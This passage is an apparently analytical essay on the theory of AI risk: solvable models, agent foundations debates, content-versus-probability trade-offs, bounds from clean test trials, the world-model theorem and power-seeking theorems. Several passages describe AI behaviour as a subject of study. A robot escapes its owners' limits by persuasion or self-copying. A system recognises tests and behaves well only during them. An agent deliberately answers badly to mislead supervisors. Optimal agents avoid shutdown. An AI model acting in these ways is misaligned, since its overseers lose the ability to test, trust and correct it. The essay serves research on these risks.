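They illustrate the last step with a robot whose owners have drawn a chalk circle around it and told it to stay inside. The robot could persuade a person to act for it, build a second robot that nobody has told to stay put, rub out the chalk, or discover a trick its owners had never thought of. A model therefore needs at least one of four things: other agents who respond flexibly, a way for the agent to copy itself, restrictions that are physical parts of the world, or facts about the world that the designers do not know.

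Whatever the argument, somebody must also have designed or chosen every model to be a reasonably accurate picture of the thing they are studying. This condition excludes using the rules of chess to study a war between medieval kingdoms, even though they are a good model of the game of chess. It also excludes models that a theorist has rigged to end in extinction.

### Informative models may be too hard to solve

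Theorists can prove the most about models that they can solve. Kovarik and colleagues count a model as solvable only if, for each goal that people might give the agent, an outstanding team of experts should be able to find a nearly optimal strategy and prove that it is nearly optimal. Simple toy problems and some variants of poker meet this standard, but the real world and a Newtonian simulation of it do not.

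Every feature in the table makes a model harder to solve. None of the example environments that Kovarik and colleagues use to separate the conditions passes the test. They conclude that it might be exceedingly difficult to evaluate extinction risk rigorously through theory. Experiments might not solve this problem, since they could require people to build increasingly powerful AI, which might itself be dangerous. If the danger is real, researchers might be unable to detect it with existing scientific methods.

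Kovarik and colleagues do not prove that an informative model must be unsolvable. They offer a list of examples and a plausible guess about complexity. Their standard may also be stricter than a proof requires, because a theorist might be able to prove something about how powerful agents treat people without working out what those agents would do. John Nash proved that the first player can always win the board game Hex, though his proof does not show how. Similarly, the path test for causal influence diagrams can establish that an agent has no incentive to control a variable without the analyst having to find the agent's best policy. Kovarik and colleagues also leave room for theorists to make progress by dividing the problem into parts and studying each with a manageable model.

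The lack of a proof that AI is dangerous does not show that it is safe. Suppose someone gives the danger a probability of 50%. They think theorists would have had a 2% chance of finding a proof by now if the danger were real, and no chance if it were not. The lack of a proof should then lower their probability only to about 49.5%. The difficulty of proving things about AI is no evidence of danger either, since proofs would be just as hard to find if the danger were not real.

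Even solvable models are open to the complaint that modest assumptions yield too little. Theorists can solve a small model with a fixed set of actions because it makes very strong assumptions about the environment. If they relax those assumptions to cover the real world, they can usually still make claims such as "for every goal, there is a dangerous amount of optimisation", but they can no longer calculate the amount.

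### Momentum and fitness

The objections so far concern particular claims and models, which theorists might improve. Richard Ngo raised a more general doubt about whether intelligence can have a precise theory. According to the wiki page *Something like realism about rationality*, he introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018. He used it for a mindset that treats reasoning and intelligence as more like momentum in physics than fitness in biology.

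Momentum is mass times velocity. If a 2-kilogram cart moving at 3 metres per second hits a stationary 1-kilogram cart and sticks to it, the pair moves at 2 metres per second. This can be calculated without knowing what the carts are made of.

Fitness is an organism's tendency to survive and leave offspring, and biology makes little sense without it. But no biologist can write down a simple equation for the fitness of an arctic fox. A white coat helps the fox while there is snow and exposes it when the snow melts. The fox's fitness depends on almost everything about its body and surroundings. Ngo suspected that intelligence is like fitness in this way, partly because intelligence looks messy in humans, animals and neural networks.

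He later decided that he had expressed the disagreement badly. He thought the important question was how much people can learn about the AI systems they are worried about by considering the limit of arbitrarily high intelligence. Einstein learned a great deal by imagining what happens at the speed of light, but it is much less clear that Darwin would have learned anything by imagining a perfectly fit animal, which lives forever and has infinitely many children. The concept of fitness is useful, but "perfect fitness" may not mean anything. If "perfect rationality" is also meaningless, then formalisms like AIXI, which start with a perfectly rational agent, start in the wrong place.

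Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher and co-author of *Embedded Agency*, replied that rationality probably is closer to fitness than to momentum, but that this makes little difference to whether people should study it. Biologists have the theory of evolution even though they cannot write down the fitness of a fox, and Demski wanted an equivalent theory for agents.

He gave kin selection as an example of a theory that biologists have built on the concept of fitness. According to Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping relatives tends to spread when

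$$rb > c$$

Here *c* is the cost to the helper and *b* the benefit to the relative, both measured in offspring, and *r* is how closely the two are related, which is ½ for full siblings. If helping a sibling costs an animal one offspring and gives the sibling three more, then ½ × 3 = 1.5, which is greater than 1, so the gene should spread. A biologist can use the rule without a general formula for fitness, but has to estimate *b* and *c* in the field. Similarly, a theory of agents could be useful even if people had to measure some of its quantities separately for each AI system.

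Demski partly agreed with Ngo about the limit of perfect rationality. He argued that researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are, mostly try to replace this ideal with something more physically realistic. One result is logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. It treats rationality as a way of improving with limited resources, although Demski conceded that it still needs massive computing power. Ngo was unconvinced. He thought that if the ideal is incoherent, researchers are unlikely to get far by starting there and working back towards reality.

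### What engineers can build on an imprecise theory

Shah's objection applies whether or not perfect rationality makes sense. He argued that people build complicated things in layers, and that each layer has to be reliable enough for the people working above it to ignore what happens below. A programmer who writes "x + y" in Python can expect the right sum without thinking about circuits. In C, the programmer has to remember that some sums are too large to store in the usual way.

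Small errors matter more as layers accumulate. If each layer works as its users expect 90% of the time, and layers fail independently, the probability that five layers all work is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. If each layer works 99.9% of the time, the probability is about 0.995.

*Something like realism about rationality* restates Shah's argument as three premises:

- It is very hard to use a relatively imprecise theory to build things two or more levels above it.
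- Real systems with human-level AI are two or more levels above mathematical theories of how an agent reasons as a part of its world.
- Those theories will always be relatively imprecise.

If all three are true, engineers will find it very hard to use such a theory to build safe AI. Shah had in mind a chain in which theorists influence machine learning research, which then influences the design of advanced AI. He admitted these steps are not exactly layers of abstraction, but thought the same difficulty arises.

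Shah thought imprecise theories could still be useful. Anyone who knows that bacteria evolve can see why overusing antibiotics might breed resistant strains, a conclusion only one step from the theory. By contrast, engineers needed the concept of a logic gate to build search engines, but nobody could explain a search engine in terms of logic gates alone. Shah was optimistic about some imprecise ideas in machine learning safety because researchers can apply them directly to existing systems.

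This makes his objection weaker against causal influence diagrams than against a general theory of agency. Someone analyzing a recommender draws that recommender's own posts, users and reward, so the diagram is only about one step from the system. The path test is limited because it cannot measure an incentive, but an engineer does not have to build five more layers on top of it.

Several replies challenge the premise about imprecision. One participant pointed out that computers keep working when some transistors fail, because engineers design the higher layers to tolerate failures. For instance, if a component fails 10% of the time, a majority vote of three independent copies will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. Engineers can do this only if they know roughly how often the parts fail and whether they tend to fail together. Shah said he would be surprised if mathematical theories of agency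 came with error bounds tight enough to be useful.

The same participant argued that people have built successful companies and governments on imprecise theories, such as those of management and liberalism. Shah replied that these were examples of building one level above a theory. The examples are also less reassuring than they look, because people improved companies and governments through long experience of failure.

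Demski's best reply was that a theory of agents might support the kind of safety argument used in computer security, even if it predicted behaviour poorly. Such an argument rests on a few assumptions, each very likely to be true, and doesn't require predicting exactly what attackers will do. Shah answered that the assumptions have to be about the system people actually build. If the theory is several steps away from that system, it will be hard even to state the right assumptions and nearly impossible to be confident in them. This seems correct, but it applies only when the theory is far from the system, so a theorist who could check an assumption directly in the finished system would have an answer to it.

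Demski agreed with Shah that the crux was whether a theory of rationality can be precise enough to support further layers. The wiki page raises the separate difficulty that even a precise theory might be of little help with AI systems that people built without using it. Demski expected that learning to build agents from the ground up would also help people make rough predictions about other agents.

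Demski shared Shah's pessimism about whether a better theory of agents would arrive in time to affect real AI systems. But he was more pessimistic than Shah about aligning AI without one, so he worked on it anyway.

### Mathematics or science?

The argument resumed in August 2025 with *Agent foundations*, in which Altair tried to explain why the field seems strange to outsiders. Scientists look for theories that fit their observations, and mathematicians derive theorems from axioms that need not describe anything real. Researchers in agent foundations want to understand agents in the real world, but their methods are almost entirely mathematical and philosophical, and they are still unsure which mathematical objects to study. Altair said he found it hard even to think of an experiment relevant to his work.

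An anonymous commenter objected that people find out through experiments whether a mathematical framework describes anything. Most elegant mathematics never has a practical use, and people mainly hear about the exceptions. These frameworks are also supposed to apply whatever architecture, algorithms and training data advanced AI turns out to use, and the commenter took this generality as a sign that the theorists were ignoring evidence about the systems developers were building.

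Altair had argued that he could not experiment on powerful agents because they did not exist yet. The commenter replied that humans exist, and so do AI models that are somewhat intelligent, somewhat agentic and cheap to test. If a theory of agency yields no conclusions about either, it is hard to see why anyone should trust its conclusions about the first dangerous AI. This objection is strong, and it gets stronger as AI agents become more capable.

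Another commenter, aysja, defended theory by listing ideas that came largely from abstract thought, including Einstein's work on simultaneity and Turing's machines. Most experiments also fail, so a high failure rate does not count only against theorists. The anonymous commenter replied that scientists had tested and corrected successful theories and discarded many others.

Turing's work was an important example for Altair, who believed that Turing had studied computation to build better computers. Other commenters doubted this. One recalled that Turing designed his theory to solve a problem in pure mathematics posed by David Hilbert, and that people found practical uses for it later. Someone can therefore discover the right concepts before the machines exist, but computation may be unusually easy to formalise, so we can't conclude from Turing's success that a person working on agents today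 is likely to repeat it.

Altair said that he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match the real world, and that he wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. After more than three years of work, he did not yet have one, and he would not be surprised to need a few more years. Until he or someone else produces such a theory, critics have no predictions to refute.

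Cole Wyeth, another participant, had predicted that language models would be reasonably good at approximating AIXI's simplicity-weighted predictions from the examples in a prompt, without extra training, and he reported that they apparently are. He also called the connection very loose, and a model that is good at spotting patterns might pass the test for other reasons. Still, it is a modest example of an idea from before the era of language models leading to a claim about them that an experiment could have contradicted.

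Ngo also commented that he had changed his position dramatically and now endorsed something very close to the realism about rationality he had criticised in 2018. He thought that people should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics. His comment did not explain what had changed his mind, so it gives others little reason to agree. If he is right, though, Shah's premise that theories of agency will always be imprecise may be false. Engineers would still have to find a way to apply precise theories to AI systems that nobody had designed with them in mind.

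## Whether the trade-off is forced by logic

Defenders and critics of assumption-light formalisms mostly agree that theorists give up content to gain durability. They disagree about whether the trade-off is worthwhile. A third view is that logic forces this trade-off only between nested sets of assumptions, where one set entails the other. Deleting an assumption from a list and keeping the rest produces a nested pair. But AIXI and causal influence diagrams are not nested, and neither are many other formalisms that theorists choose between. When two formalisms are not nested, one can be both more likely to apply and more informative.

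### Why people expect a trade-off

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1959) gave a general argument for a trade-off between content and probability. He measured a theory's content by its potential falsifiers, the possible observations that would contradict it. A theory with more potential falsifiers gives more information about the world, but it can be wrong in more ways, so it is less probable. Popper thought scientists should prefer improbable theories because they are easier to test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* adds that the most interesting theories are improbable but still close to the truth.

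This advice suits people who can easily recover from being wrong. A physicist whose bold theory fails an experiment can look for another, but a developer who relies on a bold theory about an AI system's motives may discover the mistake only after the system has done harm. A bold theory's improbability is therefore a real drawback in alignment.

The ecologist Richard Levins argued in a 1966 article that population biologists face a different trade-off, among the generality, realism and precision of their models. For instance, a model fitted to the fish in one lake may predict next year's catch precisely but be useless for any other lake. According to Odenbaugh (2003), in *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology*, Levins's reasons were that biological systems are complex and biologists have severe limitations. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that modellers cannot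 always vary the three properties independently, so the trade-off would not be necessary. Odenbaugh thinks their objection fails. Weisberg (2006), in *Forty years of 'the strategy'*, also defends Levins, and reads him as justifying the use of several idealised models instead of one. Levins replied that he had described tendencies in how biologists build models, and had not meant his three strategies as a complete list.

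If Levins's trade-off comes from the limitations of biologists, logic does not force it. Newton's law of gravitation is both general and precise, since it predicts the motion of apples and moons very accurately. Kovarik and colleagues worry that informative models of extinction may be too hard to solve, which also seems to be a concern about what experts can manage. *The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building* similarly concludes from three case studies that another modelling trade-off depends on context and is not a strict theoretical limit.

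### The law of decreasing credibility

The economist Charles Manski described a trade-off closer to the one in alignment theory. In *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003), he called it the law of decreasing credibility, which holds that a conclusion becomes less believable as the assumptions behind it get stronger. He illustrated it with missing data.

Suppose a town council surveys a large random sample of voters and asks whether they voted in the last election. 80% respond, and 60% of those who respond say yes. The council therefore knows that 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the sample answered yes. It knows nothing about the 20% who did not respond. If none of them voted, the total is 48%, and if all of them voted, it is 68%. Manski's general formula is

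$$P(\text{yes} \mid \text{response})\,P(\text{response}) \;\le\; P(\text{yes}) \;\le\; P(\text{yes} \mid \text{response})\,P(\text{response}) + P(\text{no response})$$

The council can get a narrower range by assuming something about the people who did not respond.

| Assumption about the people who did not respond | Share of all voters who voted |
|---|---|
| None | 48% to 68% |
| Between 40% and 80% of them voted | 56% to 64% |
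| They voted at the same rate as those who responded | 60% |

Each assumption in the table entails the one above it. As the council moves down the table, its answer becomes more exact and less credible. Even if the council surveyed a million people, the range without assumptions would still be 48% to 68% if 20% did not respond. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, distinguishes this identification problem, which remains however large the sample is, from the statistical imprecision that a larger sample reduces.

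The assumption in the last row concerns answers that nobody gave, so the survey cannot refute it. Manski says that researchers are tempted to make such assumptions because colleagues and the public reward definite findings. Some statisticians have found the alternative too weak to be worth using. William Cochran was one of them. He and two colleagues had suggested a similar worst-case analysis in 1954, but he later decided that the resulting errors were too large to be useful.

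But a weak assumption can still support a decisive conclusion when the answer is the same wherever in the range the truth lies. The council can tell that at least 40% of voters voted without assuming anything about the missing 20%, but it cannot tell whether a majority did. If 65% of respondents had said yes, the range would have been 52% to 72%, and the council could have concluded that a majority voted.

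### Nested and unrelated assumptions

The council could also count the names that officials marked on the register at the polling station as people voted. Suppose it finds that 57% voted. This answer is exact, and it does not depend on why some people ignored the survey. It also does not require people to have told the truth about whether they voted, which every row of the table assumes. It does require the officials to have kept the register accurately.

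The assumption that the register is accurate does not entail that people ignore surveys at random, or vice versa. If the council gives the register a 95% chance of being accurate, and random non-response a 10% chance, counting the marks is safer than assuming random non-response and just as exact. This is consistent with Manski's law if "strength" means logical strength. But the improvement required different data. Manski summarises empirical inference as assumptions plus data leading to conclusions, so someone who cannot get other data has fewer ways to improve an inference.

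Popper gave an astronomical example that includes an unrelated pair. (The orbits he had in mind are closed ones, and a circle counts as an ellipse.)

- *p*: All heavenly bodies move in circles.
- *q*: All planets move in circles.
- *r*: All heavenly bodies move in ellipses.
- *s*: All planets move in ellipses.

*p* entails the other three, and *s* follows from each of them, so *p* is the most informative and *s* the most probable. But *q* and *r* do not entail each other. A planet with an elongated elliptical orbit would refute *q* but not *r*, while a comet with an egg-shaped orbit would do the reverse. Popper called such pairs non-comparable. Logic alone can't determine which of them has more content or which is more probable.

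This supports the third view but is also a problem for it. A theorist who claims that one formalism is more informative than an unrelated one needs a measure of information that logic does not provide. Popper thought that any scale for ranking all statements would have to contain an arbitrary element. The council avoids the problem because it has a particular question, and a range of one point is more informative about that question than a range of twenty. Alignment theorists can do the same by asking which formalism helps more with a given decision, though people who care about different decisions may rank the formalisms differently.

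A trade-off can also return after theorists have found all the easy improvements. If they list every known formalism with the probability that it applies and its usefulness for some decision, they can cross off any that does worse than another on both counts. Among those that remain, a theorist who wants more usefulness must accept a lower probability. Similarly, a shopper may find a laptop that is both cheaper and faster than their own, but among the best deals in the shop, the faster ones cost more. The third view gives theorists a reason to keep looking for formalisms that improve on both counts, but it doesn't guarantee that they will find one.

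### Ten thousand trials without a failure

One of the most useful results with no assumptions about a system's internals comes from elementary statistics. Suppose testers run a system through 10,000 independent trials and it never fails. If its chance of failure in each trial is *p*, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰. This is less than 5% whenever

$$p > 1 - 0.05^{1/10{,}000} \approx 0.0003$$

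The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.03%. This means a system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every trial. The probability that this system's failure rate is below 0.03% need not be 95%, because it also depends on what the testers believed beforehand.

The result applies equally to a neural network, a human pilot and a machine that nobody understands. It also gives a number, which the weak claims in the previous section could not. A theorist who knew the system's architecture in detail, but could not calculate its failure rate from it, would know less about how often it fails.

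The trials have to be independent. Suppose the system always does the same thing in the same situation, and the testers used only 100 situations, repeating each one 100 times. They have then run only 100 independent trials, and the bound rises from 0.03% to about 3%.

The failure rate in deployment must also match the failure rate in the trials. Manski's formula shows how much depends on this. Suppose 1% of the situations in deployment are of a kind that the testers never tried, and they know nothing about how the system behaves there. In the worst case, it fails in all of them. The bound on its overall failure rate is then

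$$0.99 \times 0.0003 + 0.01 \times 1 \approx 0.0103$$

or about 1.03%, which is 34 times higher than before. Running a million clean trials instead of 10,000 would only reduce it to about 1.0003%. The testers have an identification problem, and more trials of the same kind can't solve it.

The arithmetic doesn't depend on any assumption about the system's internals, but those internals can make deployment differ from the trials. Unlike a kettle, an AI system might recognise tests and behave well only during them. Such a system could pass 10,000 or ten million tests and then fail constantly in deployment.

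### Agents that must contain a world model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a more surprising result in *General agents contain world models*. Any agent that is good enough at a sufficiently varied set of long tasks has learned a model of its environment, whether or not anyone designed it to. This includes "model-free" agents, which some AI developers build to learn to act without an explicit model to plan with. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued that intelligent behaviour could emerge without such a model, because the world is its own best model.

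*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" has many meanings, including learned simulators and systems that generate video. Richens and colleagues use it more narrowly to mean an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities, which are the chances that a given action in a given state will lead to each possible next state.

Their theorem assumes that the environment has these properties:

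- It has a finite number of states, and the agent has at least two actions.
- The next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action.
- The transition probabilities never change.
- The agent can get from every state to every other state.
- The agent always observes the state it is in.

The agent receives a goal and chooses actions in pursuit of it. A simple goal is to reach some state now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these, and its depth is the number of steps in the sequence. A goal can also offer a choice, such as "repair the machine, or find an engineer and report the fault". Richens and colleagues assume that the agent does not choose at random, and that for every goal of depth *n* or less

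$$P(\text{success}) \;\ge\; (1-\delta) \times P(\text{success of the best possible agent})$$

For example, if δ = 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. The theorem contains no assumptions about the agent's architecture or training and does not require its preferences to be rational.

### How to read the model from the agent's choices

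The proof is a method for extracting the probabilities by asking the agent to choose between goals. Suppose a machine has a lever that produces a good part 30% of the time, and someone wants to learn this number without touching the lever. They give the agent the goal of either pressing button A now and then getting *at most k* good parts from the next 100 pulls, or pressing button B now and then getting *more than k*.

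When *k* is 10, the agent should press B, because 100 pulls will almost certainly produce more than 10 good parts. When *k* is 50, it should press A. The questioner can find where the agent switches by trying every value of *k*. The best possible agent switches at 30, and 30/100 is the lever's success rate.

An imperfect agent can switch in the wrong place only if its mistakes reduce its chance of success by no more than δ allows. With a δ of 0.1, it must switch at exactly 30, because a wrong choice at any value of *k* would reduce that chance by more than a tenth. With a δ of 0.5, it could switch anywhere from 28 to 32.

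In general, the error in the extracted probability satisfies

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where *P* is the true probability of a transition and *P̂* is the estimate. The bound gets tighter as the agent succeeds more often or can pursue longer goals.

| True probability | Goal depth *n* | δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
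| 0.5 | 101 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 10,001 | 0.1 | 0.0075 |
| 0.001 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.0047 |

Even an agent that does only a tenth as well as possible must have learned something about its environment if its goals are long enough. But the error of 0.0047 in the last row is nearly five times the true probability, so the extracted model might assign a probability of zero to a one-in-a-thousand event. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent may not need to learn some rare transitions, which matters for safety because many disasters are rare. To guarantee an error of at most a tenth of the true probability, the agent would have to handle goals about 222,000 steps deep.

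The theorem is not vacuous in the way that the claim about utility maximisers was. The "good regulator theorem" of 1970 was supposed to show that anything that controls a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that it only shows, under strong assumptions, that the controller has a deterministic policy, so an agent that takes the same action in every state would count as a "model". Their own theorem excludes such an agent because it would fail at too many goals. They also prove that an agent that cares only about the next step needs no world model, because even if it is optimal, nobody can learn anything about the transition probabilities from its policy.

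The method was tested on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every trained agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's competence assumption. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank with goal depth at about the rate in the theorem. So the assumption may be stronger than it needs to be, at least in small environments. The theorem doesn't establish whether an agent uses the model encoded in its policy to plan.

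### What happens when a theorist drops an assumption

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose at random and agents that cannot fully observe their environment. This is a nested change, so logically the conclusion should get no stronger, and the proved bound did get weaker. For a transition with a probability of 0.5, goals of depth 201 and a δ of 0.1, the original theorem limits the error to 0.053 and the extended one limits it to 0.079. The extended theorem also requires δ to be less than 0.5, because an agent that chooses between A and B by tossing a coin succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, yet its choices reveal nothing about the environment.

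The extension to partly hidden environments covers even an agent that sees the same thing in every state, and so seems to have no way of knowing where it is. Such an agent can satisfy the goals in the proof by choosing correctly between A and B and then moving at random until it happens to do everything required, though it may never find out that it has succeeded. This works because the goals refer to the true states of the environment and the agent has unlimited time. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred to the agent's observations instead, an optimal agent might not need to know the underlying world at all, and that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false.

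Cifuentes also proved a result that seems to break the rule about nested assumptions. The goals in the original proof allow a huge number of alternative sequences, because 100 pulls can produce 30 good parts in many orders. Cifuentes required competence only at goals with at most two alternative sequences. This assumption is weaker, but for a deterministic agent with a δ below 0.5, the error in the extracted model shrinks faster as goals get longer, roughly as (log *n*)/*n* instead of 1/√*n*.

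Theorists who drop an assumption can end up with a sharper conclusion than before if the old proofs got less from their assumptions than they could have. Logic allows this because the original assumption already entailed the sharper conclusion, even though nobody had found the proof. The rule that a weaker assumption cannot entail more than a stronger one that includes it applies to everything that follows from them, including results no one has derived yet.

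### Where the assumptions go

The clean trials and the world-model theorem both give a definite number without any stated assumption about a system's architecture. The path test for causal influence diagrams doesn't need such an assumption either, but all three have other requirements.

| | Ten thousand clean trials | World-model theorem | Path test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Internals** | None stated, but the system must not behave differently because it recognises a test | None about architecture or training | None |
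| **Goals** | None | The agent pursues whatever goal it receives | The analyst knows what the agent optimises |
| **Competence** | None, because the trials measure it | Close enough to optimal on every goal up to a certain depth | Optimal |
| **Environment** | Deployment resembles the trials, which are independent | Finite, unchanging, fully observed, with every state reachable | The causal graph is correct |

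The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues fits the same pattern, since it assumes nothing about the agent's architecture but does assume that the agent acts optimally under every change in its environment. A critic could conclude that the third view only moves the strong assumptions elsewhere. A theorist who refuses to guess how a future AI will work has to guess how competent it will be or what world it will face.

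This is a fair description of what happens, but the new assumption need not be as risky as the one it replaces. Nobody today can check an assumption about the internals of an AI system that developers will build in the 2030s. If a theorist can replace it with one that people will be able to check or make true when the system is built, the result is safer to rely on. The register was safer to rely on than the survey for the same reason, because the council could ask how the officials kept it but had no way to ask the people who ignored the survey.

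The world-model theorem does less well by this standard. It assumes an environment much simpler than the real one, where transition probabilities change and agents observe only a small part of their surroundings. Its competence assumption covers an enormous number of goals, with more than 10³⁰ single-step goals even in the small environment that Richens and colleagues used for their experiments. The proof uses only a small subset of these goals, but even those are awkward to check. To calculate δ, people must know how often the best possible agent would succeed, which depends on the same transition probabilities they hoped to extract. They could instead set the agent the goals and count its successes, but then they would see what happened after each pull of the lever and could estimate the probability by counting those outcomes.

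Richens and colleagues hope that extracting world models will help people supervise agents that know more about their environment than the supervisors do. But these supervisors have to assume that the agent is competent. If the agent deliberately answered some questions badly, it would violate the theorem's assumption and give them a false model. The theorem is more convincing as a limit on what developers can build. Under its assumptions, no training method can produce an agent that is good at long, varied tasks but has learned nothing about how its environment works. This conclusion is substantial, although it leaves open what the agent will do with its knowledge.

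The clean trials do better because people can partly control how closely deployment resembles them. In the earlier example, the 1% of unfamiliar situations accounted for almost all of the 1.03% bound. If the operators could detect unfamiliar requests and refuse all but one in a hundred of them, these would make up about 0.01% of the requests the system handled, and the bound would fall to about 0.04%. But the operators would also turn away requests that the system might have handled well, and they would need a detector that works on requests nobody has seen before.

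## What power-seeking theorems predict

Instrumental convergence is the best-known attempt to predict what advanced AI will do without knowing how it works or what its goals are. Stephen Omohundro argued for it in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated it in its standard form in 2012. Bostrom claimed that some intermediate goals would help an agent "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He listed staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, getting smarter, developing better technology and acquiring resources. An AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of π could calculate more of them if it kept running and had more computers, and it might treat anyone able to switch it off as a threat. Later writers often group these goals under the term "power".

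It is easy to run several claims together here. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one, because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. Thorstad adds that people who do pursue money rarely rob banks for it, and hardly anyone pursues world domination. An argument from convergence to catastrophe therefore has to establish three things:

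- Power would be useful to agents with many different goals.
- Agents with many different goals would try to get power, given what it costs.
- They would try to get so much that their success would permanently disempower humanity.

Theorists have mostly tried to prove versions of the claim about what agents would try to get.

### Counting reward functions

The most influential theorems come from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which appeared at a leading machine learning conference in 2021. They model the world as a finite set of states that the agent can always observe. The agent's action and the present state determine the probability of each next state, and the agent gets a reward that depends on the state it is in. They define the agent's power in state *s* as

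$$\text{POWER}_{D}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here *D* is a probability distribution over reward functions *R*, and *V*\* is the largest total reward that an agent with reward function *R* can expect from *s* onwards. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less. Turner and colleagues subtract *R*(*s*) because the agent cannot control where it starts. The fraction in front turns the total into a weighted average of later rewards. Power is how well an agent could do from its present position, averaged over the goals it might have.

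Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number from 0 to 1. An agent in a shutdown state can never leave, so its power there is 1/2, the average reward of a single state. If it could settle in the better of two states, its power would be 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With nine states to choose from, all one step away, its power would be 0.9.

These figures depend on the distribution. If the only goal in the distribution is to be shut down, the shutdown state gives the agent as much power as possible. Turner and colleagues avoid this problem by taking any reward function and counting the ways to reassign its rewards among the states.

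For example, suppose a robot can end up in the kitchen, in the garden or switched off, and the three end states give rewards of 3, 1 and 0 per step in some order. There are six ways to assign the rewards. Being switched off has the reward of 3 in two of them. In the other four, a robot that maximises its long-run average reward should stay on and go to whichever place has the reward of 3. The proportions would be the same for any three different rewards. With 99 places to go instead of two, staying on would be best under 99% of the assignments.

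The general theorem concerns agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. Roughly, if one set of end states contains a relabelled copy of another, then for any starting rewards, at least as many ways of assigning them to states favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Since an agent in a shutdown state can go nowhere else, optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game *Pac-Man*. A player about to run into a ghost can reach one "game over" state by continuing, or thousands of other end states by turning round. Most reward functions therefore favour turning round, even though most of them do not resemble the game's real score.

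The unlimited future matters because it lets the agent make a long journey without losing anything. If rewards are random, an agent that cares only about the next step shows no such tendency, since every state it can reach next is equally likely to be good. The theorem also constrains only where agents stay, not which states they pass through on the way. For example, a robot may pass through a spot where it could idle forever. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where gaining power is a detour for most reward functions.

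"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" goes beyond its proofs when it conjectures that agents with long horizons will accumulate resources at the expense of others. It also acknowledges that designers try to choose good reward functions, so the reward functions counted in its theorems are not equally likely in practice.

### Turner's change of mind

Turner came to think that this work had little to do with how developers train AI. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) wrote that he had "misdirected thousands of hours" on power-seeking theorems because he had believed that reinforcement learning creates systems that seek reward. He argued that in modern methods, the reward mainly controls how strongly each experience changes the network. The resulting system might seek reward, seek something else, or have no particular goal. Proving what is optimal for a reward function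 doesn't show which of these will happen.

He also attacked counting arguments in general, quoting Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope at length. They give the example of a network learning to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers, including those with leading zeros, and a training set covers only some of them. Networks learn to add new pairs correctly, even though almost all the functions that fit the training set are wrong nearly everywhere else. Training strongly favours some functions over others, so a theorist cannot predict the result by counting functions.

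Turner was arguing against the worry that developers would get a scheming AI without trying to build an agent, just by training ever larger language models on text and then lightly adjusting them. He was still worried about people turning models into agents and giving them large projects. In the discussion that followed, he agreed that training an AI for a very long time to achieve outcomes in rich environments could be a very bad idea, though he didn't think it would obviously end in disaster. Developers now train models to carry out long tasks as agents, so this exception to his argument matters more than it did in 2024.

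He has been less critical of a sequel he wrote with Prasad Tadepalli in 2022. It replaces optimality with the weaker assumption that changing an agent's goal can redirect its behaviour towards different outcomes. This covers agents that settle for a good enough plan and agents that pick the best of a few random plans. The original proofs assumed optimality but did not need it. But the sequel still relies on counting goals, so by itself it does not answer the point about addition.

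### Random goals and four kinds of power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) drops the assumption that agents maximise a sum of rewards. He represents an agent's situation as a finite decision tree, in which choices and chance events lead to one of at least three final outcomes. At each position in the tree, the agent can bring about a set of lotteries, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries.

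Tarsney still assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, but its utility function can assign any number from 0 to 1 to each outcome. Since nobody knows the agent's goals, he draws this function at random from a distribution that meets three conditions:

- It does not favour any outcome. If one swaps the utilities of two outcomes, the result is as likely as the original.
- It rules out no region of possible utility functions in advance.
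- It gives no probability to agents that value every outcome equally, since they have no goals.

Many distributions meet these conditions, and a result has to hold for all of them. Tarsney considers an agent with random goals that chooses between a more powerful position and a less powerful one. He calls power *weakly* convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the less powerful one, *strictly* convergent if it is more likely to, and *absolutely* convergent if it does so with probability 1. Whether power is convergent in any of these senses depends on what "more powerful" means, and he considers four definitions.

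| Definition | What the more powerful position offers | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery that the other position offers, plus some more | Strict |
| Interiority | Every lottery that the other position offers, with room to change each one in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | A relabelled copy of the other position's lotteries, plus some more | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | A relabelled copy of the other position's lotteries, with room to change each one in every direction | Strict |

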